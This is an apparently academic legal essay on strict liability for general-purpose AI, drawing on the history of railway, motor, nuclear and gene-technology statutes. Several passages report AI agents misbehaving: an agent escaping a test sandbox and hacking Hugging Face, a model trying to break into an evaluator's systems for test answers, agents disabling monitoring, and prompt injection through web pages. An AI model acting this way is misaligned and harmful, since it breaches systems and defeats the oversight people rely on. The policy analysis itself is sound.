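No single explanation fits all ten statutes, and the ten are not all independent cases. The Act of 1871 adapted the Act of 1838, the aviation Act of 1922 followed the pattern for motor cars, and the same parliament passed the two German Acts of 1990 within months of each other. If one legislature copies another, the second statute is weak evidence that the same cause led to both.

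The record also contains much more about technologies that got a statute than about those that did not. Steamships are an exception, because the drafters of 1871 gave a reason for omitting them. Nobody recorded why parliament never considered a special rule for most other machines. Testing the explanations properly would require a list of all the hazards a legislature might have covered, and historians have not compiled one.

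### Should one rule cover every special danger?

Kötz, a German law professor, argued in 1970 that the German statutes closely followed the development of transport and energy but always lagged behind the technology, leaving the courts without a suitable rule in the meantime. He and other scholars, including Deutsch and von Caemmerer, proposed a general clause. One version would have tidied up the separate statutes and added a clause for everything else, and a more radical one would have replaced them all. Brüggemeier reports that every such initiative in Germany has failed.

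Courts can partly fill the gap by requiring more care from people who use a new machine. Zech explains that this is a poor substitute for strict liability because a court can't specify the right precautions until somebody has studied the danger. If the court demands care that nobody can achieve, the operator is always breaking a duty, and people at risk can ask the court to forbid the activity. Strict liability is supposed to let a useful activity continue while making the operator pay for its accidents.

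#### The case for a general clause

A general clause would cover new hazards at once and remove differences that have little to do with danger. After 1900, a German passenger hurt partly through his own carelessness lost only a share of his damages, but a Prussian farmer whose slight carelessness contributed to a spark fire recovered nothing, because the old rule on property remained in force until 1940. Until 2002, strict liability for military aircraft and nuclear accidents included compensation for pain and suffering, while strict liability for trains and cars did not.

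#### The case for separate statutes

The main objection to a general clause is uncertainty. Zech accepts "special danger" as a reason for parliament to pass a statute but thinks it too vague to be the legal test. He does not think a clause for all uses of technology would be any clearer. A clause limited to dangerous things, as in France and Italy, would miss harm that comes from an activity alone, which German law on water pollution and gene technology already covers. He proposes a separate liability for the specific risks of new technologies, with patent law as a model.

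American law shows how hard it is to define which activities are dangerous enough for no-fault liability. In 1977 the *Restatement*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of accident law, listed six factors for deciding whether an activity was "abnormally dangerous", including how common it was, whether it suited its location and whether its value to the community outweighed the danger. In 2010 the Institute went back to two criteria, a particular danger and uncommon use. Using explosives is one of the few activities that courts generally recognise as abnormally dangerous, so the rule has stayed marginal.

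Uncertainty also makes insurance harder to arrange. Under a separate statute, a firm knows that it is liable and can buy cover for a known maximum. A general clause could hardly set one cap to suit both a nuclear reactor and a firework display. Under such a clause, a firm may also not learn that its activity was especially dangerous until a victim sues, when it is too late to insure against that accident.

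#### Switzerland and Austria

In Switzerland, Pierre Widmer and Pierre Wessner drafted a complete revision of liability law that included a general clause for especially dangerous activities. They published their explanatory report in 2000, and the government abandoned the project in 2009. The clause was only one of many controversial points, so the project's failure does not clearly show that the clause itself was rejected. *Der schweizerische Entwurf zur Reform des Haftpflichtrechtes*, a critical essay, also disputed the draft's treatment of the border between contract and accident law.

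Three competing drafts for reforming Austria's liability law have appeared since about 2000, and none has become law. *Tort Law Reform in Austria* describes the reform as stalled, with a slight hope of revival. Austria needs a general strict-liability clause less than Germany does, because its courts have applied strict liability by analogy to dangers similar to those the statutes cover. This gives victims some protection where the statutes have gaps, but it leaves operators with much of the uncertainty that critics expect a general clause to create.

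#### What happened in Russia

Russia's civil code of 1922 included a general clause, § 404, that imposed strict liability for any source of heightened danger. The clause developed from a Tsarist rule of 1878 that presumed railway and steamship companies to be at fault. The courts turned that presumption into strict liability, and the rule was extended to factories and mines in 1903. The general clause survived the end of the Soviet Union, and its present version, § 1079, lists trains, ships, cars, aircraft, high-voltage electricity, nuclear energy, explosives and strong poisons as examples. The operator avoids liability only by proving force majeure or that the victim intended the harm.

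The Russian clauses put steamships, which Germany never covered, under the same rule as trains. Brüggemeier considers these clauses a possible model for the twenty-first century. But their breadth let judges exclude old dangers as well as include new ones. Soviet courts interpreted § 404 very narrowly to protect state property, and did not make railways pay for damage from sparks, the harm Savigny had wanted the Prussian Act to cover in 1838.

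The clause also did nothing to ensure that a liable motorist could pay, a gap that France had to close with separate statutes.

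## Whether general-purpose AI meets the conditions of the earlier statutes

Six conditions recur in the debates over the statutes of 1838 to 1990. The danger was typical of the technology and easy to recognise, some accidents happened despite due care, and one operator controlled the activity and profited from it. The victims were often outsiders, fault was hard to prove, and insurers could cover the risk. General-purpose AI meets most of these conditions only for certain uses.

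### A typical and recognisable danger

In 1879 the German Imperial Court attributed the danger of railways to heavy loads moving fast on smooth metal. General-purpose AI has no single danger of this kind. The same model can write a birthday poem, advise a patient and run commands on a company's servers. Cvetković (2025), in *Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage*, notes that only some uses of such models are high-risk, so making their providers pay for all harm could be unfair and impractical.

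The danger is easier to describe for agents, which can act on other people's computers and may go beyond their task. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), it used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) adds that OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other services. In a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model tried to break into the institute's systems to find the answers to an impossible test.

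The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". Even if many of these were minor, legislators now have more experience of rogue agents than the Bundestag had of escaped organisms in 1990, but they have little experience of severe harm. Porcaro describes the data known to have been compromised by late July, the answers to a test of hacking skill, as fairly benign.

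### Harm that remains despite due care

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. There is some evidence that reasonable care cannot eliminate it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models are harder to supervise. If precautions depend on monitoring that an agent can switch off, even a careful developer will have some accidents.

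OpenAI replied to California's lawsuit that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of carelessness, but it also supports strict liability, because it implies that good practice does not yet remove the danger.

California takes the opposite view, claiming that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agent was responsible, which makes it harder to treat the attack as an accident that careful people could not have prevented. If California is right, the incident is weak evidence of the harm that remains after due care. However, Germany made car keepers strictly liable even though driving errors and speeding caused most car accidents before 1909.

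Shavell's distinction between care and level of activity also applies here. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) cites an investigation in which METR, an independent evaluator, described some 1,200 agents using a message board they had created. A court can judge whether the test environment was secure, but it has little basis for deciding how many experimental agents a company should run at once. Under strict liability, the company would have to weigh the expected damage from each additional agent.

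### Control and profit

A developer that tests its own model both controls the activity and profits from it, much like a railway company. Once other people use the model, the developer shares control with them. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a model that drafts an email with an agent that acts on its own. With the email, the user requests a draft and decides what to do with it. A personal agent such as OpenClaw runs on a schedule, remembers earlier sessions and sends messages on its user's behalf. Agents also interact with each other on Moltbook, a social platform that claimed more than a million registered agent accounts.

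If an AI agent sends a stranger's private files to the wrong person, the cause may be the way the developer trained the model, the user's standing instructions or a message from someone else's agent. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior argues that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that firms hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. A developer that hosts its own model can change it or cut off a customer, and the deployer decides which files and accounts the agent can access.

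It is also hard to say who profits. Cvetković suggests treating the creation of AI systems as a dangerous activity and making whoever mainly benefits from it liable, but concedes that the main beneficiary is hard to identify when users provide personal data instead of money. German courts took several years to settle the similar question of who counted as a car's keeper. The condition is therefore only partly met, though a statute could define the operator more precisely than the 1909 Act did.

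### Outsiders and customers

Hugging Face was an outsider to OpenAI's tests, as a farmer beside the track was to the railway. The company had not agreed to the tests and could do little to prevent them. People whose data is on a hacked server can do even less.

Chatbot users are more like passengers, since they choose the service and benefit from it. At least eight American states have sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to users, including children. Chatbots can also endanger people who don't use them. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

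The early railway statutes covered passengers too, so a legislature could cover chatbot users. However, Savigny's argument for compensating landowners applies less well to chatbot users.

### Fault that is hard to prove

Cvetković argues for strict liability mainly on the ground that many AI systems reach their results in ways nobody can fully explain. He distinguishes weak "black boxes", where experts can partly reconstruct which inputs mattered, from strong ones, where they can neither explain a result nor predict the next one. With a strong black box, a victim cannot trace the harm to a particular mistake in training.

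But a victim can often prove fault without explaining the model. In Lior's example, an autonomous car runs a red light, and a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. A court can also examine ordinary facts about the company, such as who was watching the alerts and how the test environment was built. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own published findings about its agents.

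A private victim of a less famous incident would have fewer documents and no attorney general involved. Even Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that it was responsible. Strict liability would not have helped with that problem, because the victim must still know whom to sue.

### A risk that can be insured

Insurability is the condition that general-purpose AI meets least well. Insurers have no long record of AI claims, and one hidden flaw can harm many users at once, as with medicines. In late 2025, several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

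*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that the availability of insurance will help determine how much AI liability is reasonable. But it need not be the deciding factor, since Germany legislated on gene technology without waiting for claims data.

### Three cases under the wording of 1871

Section 1 of the 1871 Act made whoever ran a railway liable for death or injury "in the operation of a railway", unless force majeure or the victim's fault caused the accident. Suppose a legislature replaced "railway" with "general-purpose AI model" and added damage to property.

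#### An agent breaks into another company's computers

The clause applies easily to most of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was running the agents for its own purposes, so it was the operator, and the intrusion happened in the operation of the model. The cause came from inside the activity, so force majeure would not apply. The vulnerability was previously unknown, so Hugging Face was hardly careless in not fixing it.

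The word "operation" matters because the agents were taking part in a test. The EU's new product liability directive would probably not have helped, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI was still testing the agents. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, proposes making anyone who deploys a model liable as if they had taken its actions themselves. It treats OpenAI as liable for the hack, but a court might not regard an internal test as deployment.

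The clause covers the losses less well. Nobody died or was injured, and copying test answers does not damage property in the ordinary sense. A hacked company mainly loses staff time, pays investigators and has to rebuild its systems. A modern clause would have to list such costs and state whether the company's customers can also claim for a day without service. The drafters of the nuclear conventions faced the same problem with fishermen and the shops that supplied them.

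California's lawsuit will not settle these questions. It alleges deception and a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as safety. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. It argues that the company lacked necessary safeguards, which amounts to an argument about fault. Hugging Face could claim damages under the clause without proving any of these allegations.

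English law has an older rule closer to strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when his reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. UK Human Rights Blog compares the escaped agents to that water and asks whether the type of harm must have been foreseeable. The comparison fits the escape, but the rule protects neighbouring land, so it would not easily cover a company's servers.

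The case would be harder if a customer had given the agent its task while the developer hosted the model, because both would have some control and both would benefit. Under the 1871 Act, a company that leased a railway from its owner was liable in the owner's place, but the owner did not run the trains. A developer that hosts the model keeps running it, so the clause would need a rule for two operators.

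#### A chatbot gives harmful medical advice

The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who died after reducing her medicine with ChatGPT's help. Doctors said the reduction was unsafe. Her parents have sued OpenAI. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports on a separate lawsuit that accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence.

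It is unclear whether an injury caused by acting on a chatbot's answer happens "in the operation" of a model. If a ticket clerk gave a passenger bad medical advice, the railway would not be strictly liable, because the injury would have nothing to do with the danger of trains. But a chatbot operates by producing text, so a court could treat every harmful answer as part of its operation and impose strict liability whenever someone is injured by acting on one. A court could instead limit the clause to injuries arising from some special danger, but the legislature would not have specified which one.

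The defence of the victim's own fault also causes problems. The user makes the final decision, so a company could argue that the user was careless to follow a chatbot without asking a doctor. Under the old railway rule, even slight carelessness defeated the claim, so many users would get nothing. A proportional reduction, as in the 1909 car Act, would be fairer, but a court would still have to decide how much a lonely or ill person should distrust a system that sounds confident.

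Causation is also difficult to prove. Some people with severe epilepsy die suddenly even when they take their medicine. A family would have to show that the lower dose caused the death and that the patient would not have reduced it without the chatbot. The clause contains no presumption of causation.

Cvetković draws on Wendehorst's distinction between direct harm, such as a robot hitting a pedestrian, and harm that occurs through a person's decision. On this view, strict liability can cover incorrect recommendations by medical software if the defendant has strong defences, for instance when relying on the recommendation was plainly unreasonable. That may work for software sold to hospitals. With a general chatbot, nearly every case would again involve a dispute about whether relying on the output was reasonable.

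#### A criminal downloads a model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Suppose a criminal uses such a copy to break into a hospital's computers, and patients die because doctors cannot see their records.

Under the clause, the criminal is clearly the operator, because they run the model for their own account and control it. The criminal must therefore pay, but this does not help the victims, who could already sue for intentional harm and will probably never find the criminal or recover any money. The developer no longer controls the copy, earns nothing from its use and cannot recall it, so the developer is not an operator in the sense of the earlier statutes.

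In Germany, a car's keeper remains liable for a thief's driving if the keeper's carelessness made the theft possible. A similar rule for AI would apply only if a developer's weak security had let someone steal a secret model. Downloading a model that the developer offers to everyone is not theft, even if the person who downloads it breaks the licence terms.

The Gene Technology Act is a closer precedent because it covers the release of something that may be impossible to recover. A legislature could treat publishing a model's weights as the hazardous act and make the publisher liable for the harm that follows. It would then have to decide how long the liability lasts and how it applies when others modify the model. Where a criminal had used a model to cause harm, the victim would also have to show which model it was, and the developer might reply that a rival's model would have served just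 as well.

An unmodified clause would also discourage developers from hosting their models, even though hosting makes misuse easier to stop. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in attempted cyberattacks. A developer that hosts its model could count as an operator in such a case, although it can monitor accounts and close them. A developer that publishes its weights would escape liability because it gives up that control.

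### The case for strict liability and the replies to it

#### Catastrophic risk

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law must change if companies are to answer for rogue agents and catastrophic risks. As with nuclear accidents, strict liability gives a company no added reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay. In earlier work Weil proposed dealing with this through extra damages in smaller accidents that reveal the same danger:

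extra damages = (probability of catastrophe × damage the company could not pay) ÷ probability of a smaller accident

Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 900 billion euros of damage beyond what the company could pay, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a smaller accident. The expected unpaid damage is 900,000 euros. Dividing that by the one-in-a-hundred chance of the smaller accident gives 90 million euros, which the company would pay as extra damages if that accident happened. The company then faces the full expected cost while it can still pay.

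The extra damages for catastrophic risk are hard to set because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. If it is one in ten million, they should be 9 million euros, and if it is one in 100,000, they should be 900 million. A catastrophe might also come without a smaller accident first for which a court could award them. Continental courts would find the proposal especially difficult, since their damages normally compensate victims rather than punish defendants. Without the extra damages, ordinary strict liability does much less about catastrophic risk than its supporters sometimes suggest.

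#### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) starts from the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities. She compares AI to nuclear power because the creators of both acknowledged that its capacity for harm might be enormous and that they did not fully understand it. She applies the six factors of the 1977 *Restatement* to a tool that selected patients for extra medical care and favoured White patients over Black ones, and concludes that using the tool may count as abnormally dangerous.

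Her claim is narrower than the comparison suggests, because it covers only injury to people, land or personal property from uses of AI that are themselves abnormally dangerous. The patient-selection tool is also a poor guide to general-purpose models, because it does one job and its main fault is unfair selection. Discrimination law addresses that more directly than a statute about accidents.

Henson would drop two of the six factors, how common an activity is and whether it suits its location, since neither fits AI well. German law has imposed strict liability on motorists for more than a century without requiring driving to be rare, and Shavell considers the restriction to uncommon activities a mistake. Critics could object that these two factors keep the American rule narrow. Without them, the test no longer separates a dangerous agent from many ordinary uses of software.

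#### Is an opaque machine different from a person?

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and that existing liability law is therefore inadequate. AI decisions are imperfect, but so are human ones, and courts already judge human conduct without being able to inspect a person's brain.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that courts have a standard for judging an employee's conduct and usually hold the employer liable for breaches of it. An AI system owes no duty of care, so there is no breach for its operator to answer for unless the law sets a standard for the system's conduct. The forum post's proposal would set one by treating the model's acts as the company's own.

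This resembles the German rule for steamships, whose owners were liable for the crew's wrongs. A similar rule for AI would make OpenAI liable for the hack because a person who did the same would be liable. In the medication case, the court could ask whether a competent adviser would have given the same answers. The family would not have to explain how the model worked or find a mistake in its training. They would still lose if the advice had been reasonable when the chatbot gave it.

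Cvetković accepts that the argument from opacity may weaken with time, since researchers are working on systems that can explain their results. The argument from harm that remains despite due care does not depend on opacity, so it would still hold if they succeeded.

#### When AI is safer than people

Cvetković also reports an objection called AI neutrality, which holds that a system consistently safer than people doing the same job should not face a stricter rule if those people are liable only for fault. Suppose human surgeons injure 300 patients in 100,000 operations, and 100 of these patients can prove negligence. A robot injures 150 in the same number of operations, none through anyone's fault. If each successful claim costs 100,000 euros, the hospital pays 10 million euros when it uses surgeons and 15 million when it uses the robot under strict liability, so it has a financial reason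 to use the surgeons even though they injure twice as many patients.

A supporter can answer that the fault rule for surgeons creates the distortion, because it leaves 200 injured patients without compensation. If strict liability applied to both, the hospital would pay 30 million euros with surgeons and 15 million with the robot, so it would choose the robot. German car law already avoids the problem this way. But in medicine this would mean changing the law for every operation, which goes far beyond an AI statute. Until a legislature is willing to do that, the objection is strong wherever AI replaces people who are liable only for fault.

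#### Information and withheld systems

A train can hit only what is near the track, but harm from information has no such physical limit. One wrong answer from a chatbot about a medicine can reach thousands of people, who may pass it on. The same chatbot may also prevent many injuries by sending people to hospital in time. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm the chatbot causes, but the developer would get no credit for the people it helps unless they pay for the service. The German drug liability rule avoids this by making liability depend on whether a medicine does more good than harm. The same test would leave most victims of chatbot errors without compensation.

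Dean Ball, an American writer on technology policy, warns in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that broad liability would lead developers to hold back useful products. He describes how American courts expanded product liability from the 1960s. Many vaccine makers closed or left the market, towns removed diving boards from pools, and medical malpractice premiums rose by 30 per cent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. He prefers a negligence standard.

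Ball's examples show that liability can drive out valuable services, but they do not isolate the effect of strict liability. American doctors are generally liable for negligence, so malpractice premiums rose under the kind of rule he recommends. Juries, large awards and legal costs probably mattered too. German courts applied the statutes without juries and often with limits on damages, and the railways and motor cars covered by the statutes spread quickly. Still, Ball's warning is more serious for general-purpose AI than it was for railways, because developers provide many chatbots and models for free, whereas a railway could charge most of the people who benefited from it.

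Fear of ruinous claims could also leave AI development to large companies, as Cvetković notes. A small firm with few users will cause less harm on average, but a single large claim could still ruin it, so this objection is mainly about insurance.

#### Can existing law adapt?

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that product liability can adapt to AI because it focuses on defects in the product rather than the developer's often opaque practices. This focus would help with a chatbot that repeatedly gives dangerous advice, since lawyers can test it and show the pattern. It would help less when an agent does something unexpected once and nobody can reproduce it.

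The lawsuits of 2026 show how unsettled American law is. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June, has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Courts may therefore impose strict liability without a statute, as they did in France. But a filed complaint is only a claim, and the French courts took more than thirty years after the Teffaine judgment of 1896 to establish a secure rule for cars.

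### One statute for all models, or several

Doubts about strict liability are greatest when it covers every use of AI. Abraham and Sharkey's *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises proposals to apply it to all AI harms, as the law does to people who use dynamite or tame lions. They would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation, depending on the application and type of harm. They consider it a critical question whether the law can apply such different rules to what looks like one subject.

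The table compares three possible scopes. The third applies to models with strong hacking abilities and treats publishing their weights as a hazardous act.

| Scope of the statute | Agent hacks another company | Chatbot gives bad medical advice | Criminal uses a downloaded model to hack a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose AI | Operator pays | Operator may pay, depending on what "operation" means | Only the criminal owes damages |
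| Agents that act on other people's computers | Operator pays | Ordinary law applies | Only the criminal owes damages |
| Models with strong hacking abilities | Operator pays | Ordinary law applies | Publisher pays too, if the victim can identify the model |

A statute for all general-purpose AI would be simple to announce and would cover new uses immediately. It would also apply to a school that uses a model to write newsletters, and every developer would have to prepare for claims about any harmful sentence its model produces. Such a statute would have most of the faults that critics find in a general clause for all dangerous activities.

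A statute limited to AI agents would fit the older conditions better. The danger is recognisable, the victims are often outsiders, and someone chooses to give the agent access to tools and networks. There would still be disputes about what counts as an agent, since a chatbot becomes one once its user lets it send emails or run programs. Legislators could follow the Imperial Court's method with railways and define the activity by the source of danger, here the ability to change things on other people's computers.

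A statute for dangerous capabilities could cover published models, which the other two cannot. But someone would have to measure the capabilities, and a model that seems harmless at release may become dangerous when others add tools or train it further. The statute should require that the dangerous capability caused the harm, as the Gene Technology Act does for altered traits. Otherwise a developer would be strictly liable for bad medical advice merely because the same model was good at hacking.

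## How a no-fault statute for general-purpose AI could be bounded

A legislature that chooses to cover AI agents, or models with dangerous capabilities, must also decide what triggers liability, who pays and how much. The older statutes differ on each of these points, and the most detailed recent proposals take their rules on them from nuclear law.

### The trigger

With a list like the one in the German Environmental Liability Act, a firm can know in advance whether it is liable, but AI products change faster than legislators can revise a list. The European Parliament never filled in the list in its 2020 draft.

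A capability threshold would cover new models automatically. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the threshold that the EU's AI Act uses for safety regulation. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They can also consider test results and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer knows these figures before any accident, so it knows whether it has to insure. But computation is only a rough measure of danger, and a threshold doesn't settle which harms count, so without a further condition the developer of a large model would be strictly liable even for harm caused by a bad recipe.

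Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, instead limits liability by type of incident. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout suggests possible criteria for identifying these events, including the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) and the target (such as critical infrastructure).

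A test based on the amount of damage would create an awkward boundary. If the threshold were $500 million, victims of a $510 million accident would not have to prove fault, while victims of a $490 million accident would. Nobody could tell which rule applied until someone had added up most of the losses. Deciding which events "easily could have" caused a catastrophe is even harder.

Vague triggers also lead to long lawsuits. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion until 2024 because the policies excluded acts of war.

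The two approaches would probably work best together. A statute could require insurance from developers whose systems exceed a capability threshold, and hold them liable only for specified types of incident, such as an agent breaking into or altering a computer without the owner's permission.

The statute should also apply before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods.

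### The liable person

Trout would channel all liability to the developer, as nuclear law channels it to the operator. Trout argues that developers can generally prevent accidents most cheaply, increasingly so as models become more autonomous. Channeling would also mean that insurers need to provide only one policy for each accident.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) doubts that channelling suits AI. Reactor operators are large companies that can absorb heavy losses, while many firms that build products on AI models are small. Channelling also lets other careless parties escape liability, an objection that goes back to the drafting of the Paris Convention. Tran thinks choosing the right party may not be feasible when many firms contribute to a system and nobody can trace their contributions.

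The concern about small firms is a good reason not to channel liability to deployers, but it hardly applies to the few companies that train the largest models. The difficulty of tracing contributions is partly a reason to channel liability, since victims would then not have to trace them. The problem of careless parties is more serious, because under exclusive developer liability, a deployer that gave an agent unrestricted access to its customers' accounts would owe the victims nothing.

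Making only the deployer liable would be worse, because contracts currently limit what deployers can recover from developers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If an agent caused $50 million of damage and the deployer had paid OpenAI $200,000 in that period, the deployer would owe the victim the full amount and could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, unless the statute overrode the contract. Prussia had to ban waivers before its railway rule protected workers, and an AI statute would need a similar ban for contracts between firms.

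The economic channelling that Germany used for reactors until 1975 offers a compromise. Victims could sue the developer or a careless deployer, but the developer's insurance would pay in either case. If the insurer could recover part of the money from the deployer, the deployer would still have a reason to be careful. This works best where the developer hosts the model, because the developer can include the cost of insurance in the price of each use. A deployer that runs its own copy of a published model is more like the operator in the older statutes and should have its own insurance.

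### The losses

Hugging Face would have recovered almost nothing under a statute for AI agents that covered only death, injury and property damage. A statute that also covered a hacked company's own costs would need a rule limiting how far that coverage extends.

Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's ordering system. The hospital spends $3 million to restore it and loses $2 million in income, and its suppliers lose $10 million in sales. If the statute limited recoverable losses as the revised Paris Convention does, the hospital would receive $5 million and its suppliers nothing.

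Insurers offer little cover for AI risks, which is a reason to keep the statute's list of losses short. CSIS reproduces an industry table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, only 13 offer cover and another nine offer limited cover. Insurers still cover injury and physical damage from faulty AI under some general policies, so a statute confined to these losses would be the easiest to insure. However, it would exclude most of the damage that a hacking agent does. A reasonable compromise would add the cost of restoring systems and of urgent measures to limit the damage. The statute can leave out copyright, defamation and discrimination, which have their own laws.

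### Defences and misuse by third parties

If a third party's act released the developer from liability, the statute would do little about AI-assisted crime. Nuclear operators have no such defence. Kierans and colleagues draw a weaker rule from nuclear law, under which a company is liable for harm that others cause if its own security was inadequate. They would apply this rule to AI misuse.

The answer should depend on who chose the harmful act. When an agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, no third party is involved and the developer needs no defence. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page that make an agent leak private files, that is misuse, but it works only because the agent follows instructions from strangers. That weakness comes from inside the activity, as a broken axle did under the Prussian railway Act, so it should not release the developer from liability.

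The hardest case is a criminal who directs a model to attack someone. Making the developer pay for every such crime would give it a strong reason to watch for misuse, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. The German rule on stolen cars suggests a compromise in which the developer is liable unless it proves it took proper precautions against misuse. This would bring back disputes about fault, but the victim would not have to prove it.

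A defence for acts of war needs a narrow definition because governments also sponsor cyberattacks in peacetime. The Merck case shows how long a dispute over such an attack can last. The statute could limit the defence to damage in an armed conflict.

The victim's own conduct can also limit liability. Trout would remove most defences but keep those that apply when the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their losses. A company that left an agent running after discovering that it was deleting files should not recover the cost of the later deletions. If the claimant was ordinarily careless, for example by installing a software update late, a court could reduce the damages in proportion.

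### Small firms, research and open-weight models

Small firms have the strongest claim to an exemption from the duty to insure, because a premium that a large developer would hardly notice could put them out of business. Their claim to an exemption from liability is weaker, because the danger depends on what the model can do, and a firm with ten employees can run a very capable one. An AI statute could follow the Paris Convention's rule for small research reactors, which lowers the amount they must insure and has the state cover any shortfall, so that victims don't receive less because the company that injured them is small.

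A research exemption could cover models below the capability threshold, and tests on computers with no connection to the outside world. If an agent escaped from such a test, the exemption would no longer apply. A general exemption for research would be a mistake, since the Hugging Face attack came from a research test. The statute could require less insurance of universities.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to deal with. A publisher that had to pay for all the harm strangers did with its model would probably stop publishing, and the public would lose free tools and independent research on them. But a complete exemption would let a developer avoid liability for a dangerous model by giving it away. Here too, the statute could use the capability threshold, and only those who run the model would be liable if it fell below that level. For more capable models,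 the statute would treat publication itself as hazardous and hold the publisher liable, up to a cap and for a fixed number of years. The time limit matters because an insurer can't inspect copies on other people's computers and won't promise to cover them forever.

Any exemption based on a measurement also needs a review date, or it may outlive its purpose as Germany's exemption for slow vehicles did.

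### Caps and developers that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and each year faces a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is 0.1 per cent of $10 billion, or $10 million. However strict its liability is, it has a financial reason to worry about only a tenth of the expected harm.

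A cap makes this worse if it is lower than the developer's assets, as the €2 million cap in the Parliament's 2020 draft would have been for any large company. Trout proposes setting the cap well above what the developer could pay and requiring the developer to insure the full amount. The table compares this proposal with other rules.

| Rule | Paid after the accident | Expected payment per year | Expected harm left to victims or the state |
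|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $10 billion | $10 million | $90 million |
| Cap of $5 billion, with compulsory cover | $5 billion | $5 million | $95 million |
| Cap of $15 billion, with compulsory cover | $15 billion | $15 million | $85 million |
| Compulsory cover of $15 billion, no cap | $25 billion | $25 million | $75 million |

A cap of $15 billion with compulsory cover is therefore better than uncapped liability without insurance, but others would still bear 85 per cent of the expected harm. As Kierans and colleagues observe about American nuclear law, a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm.

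The table also shows that the improvement comes from the insurance. Victims would get another $10 billion if the developer carried the same insurance but its liability were not capped, because they could claim the developer's own assets as well. The best argument for the cap is that insurers might refuse to sell the policy without one, but a policy can limit what the insurer must pay even if the developer's liability has no limit.

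The effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a precaution costing $6 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. It would be worth taking, because it would reduce the expected harm by $50 million. An uninsured developer would save only $5 million, so it would not take the precaution. With a $15 billion policy and a premium that followed the risk exactly, the developer would save $7.5 million and would take it. With a flat premium and liability capped at the same amount, it would save nothing. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a developer less careful than no insurance would. A precaution costing $20 million would also be worthwhile, but no rule in the table would make the developer pay for it, so safety regulation would have to.

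The example leaves out several things:

- Nobody knows the probability. If it were 1 per cent, every yearly figure in the table would be ten times larger.
- The developer may also cause smaller accidents that it can pay for in full. Ordinary strict liability works well for these.
- The premium would be higher than the expected payment. An insurer has to keep money available for the accident, and if investors wanted 2 per cent a year for holding $15 billion ready, that alone would cost $300 million. This is three times the whole expected harm. An insurer that spread the same capital over many unrelated risks could charge much less.
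- An accident would damage the developer's reputation and future sales, which gives it another reason to be careful.

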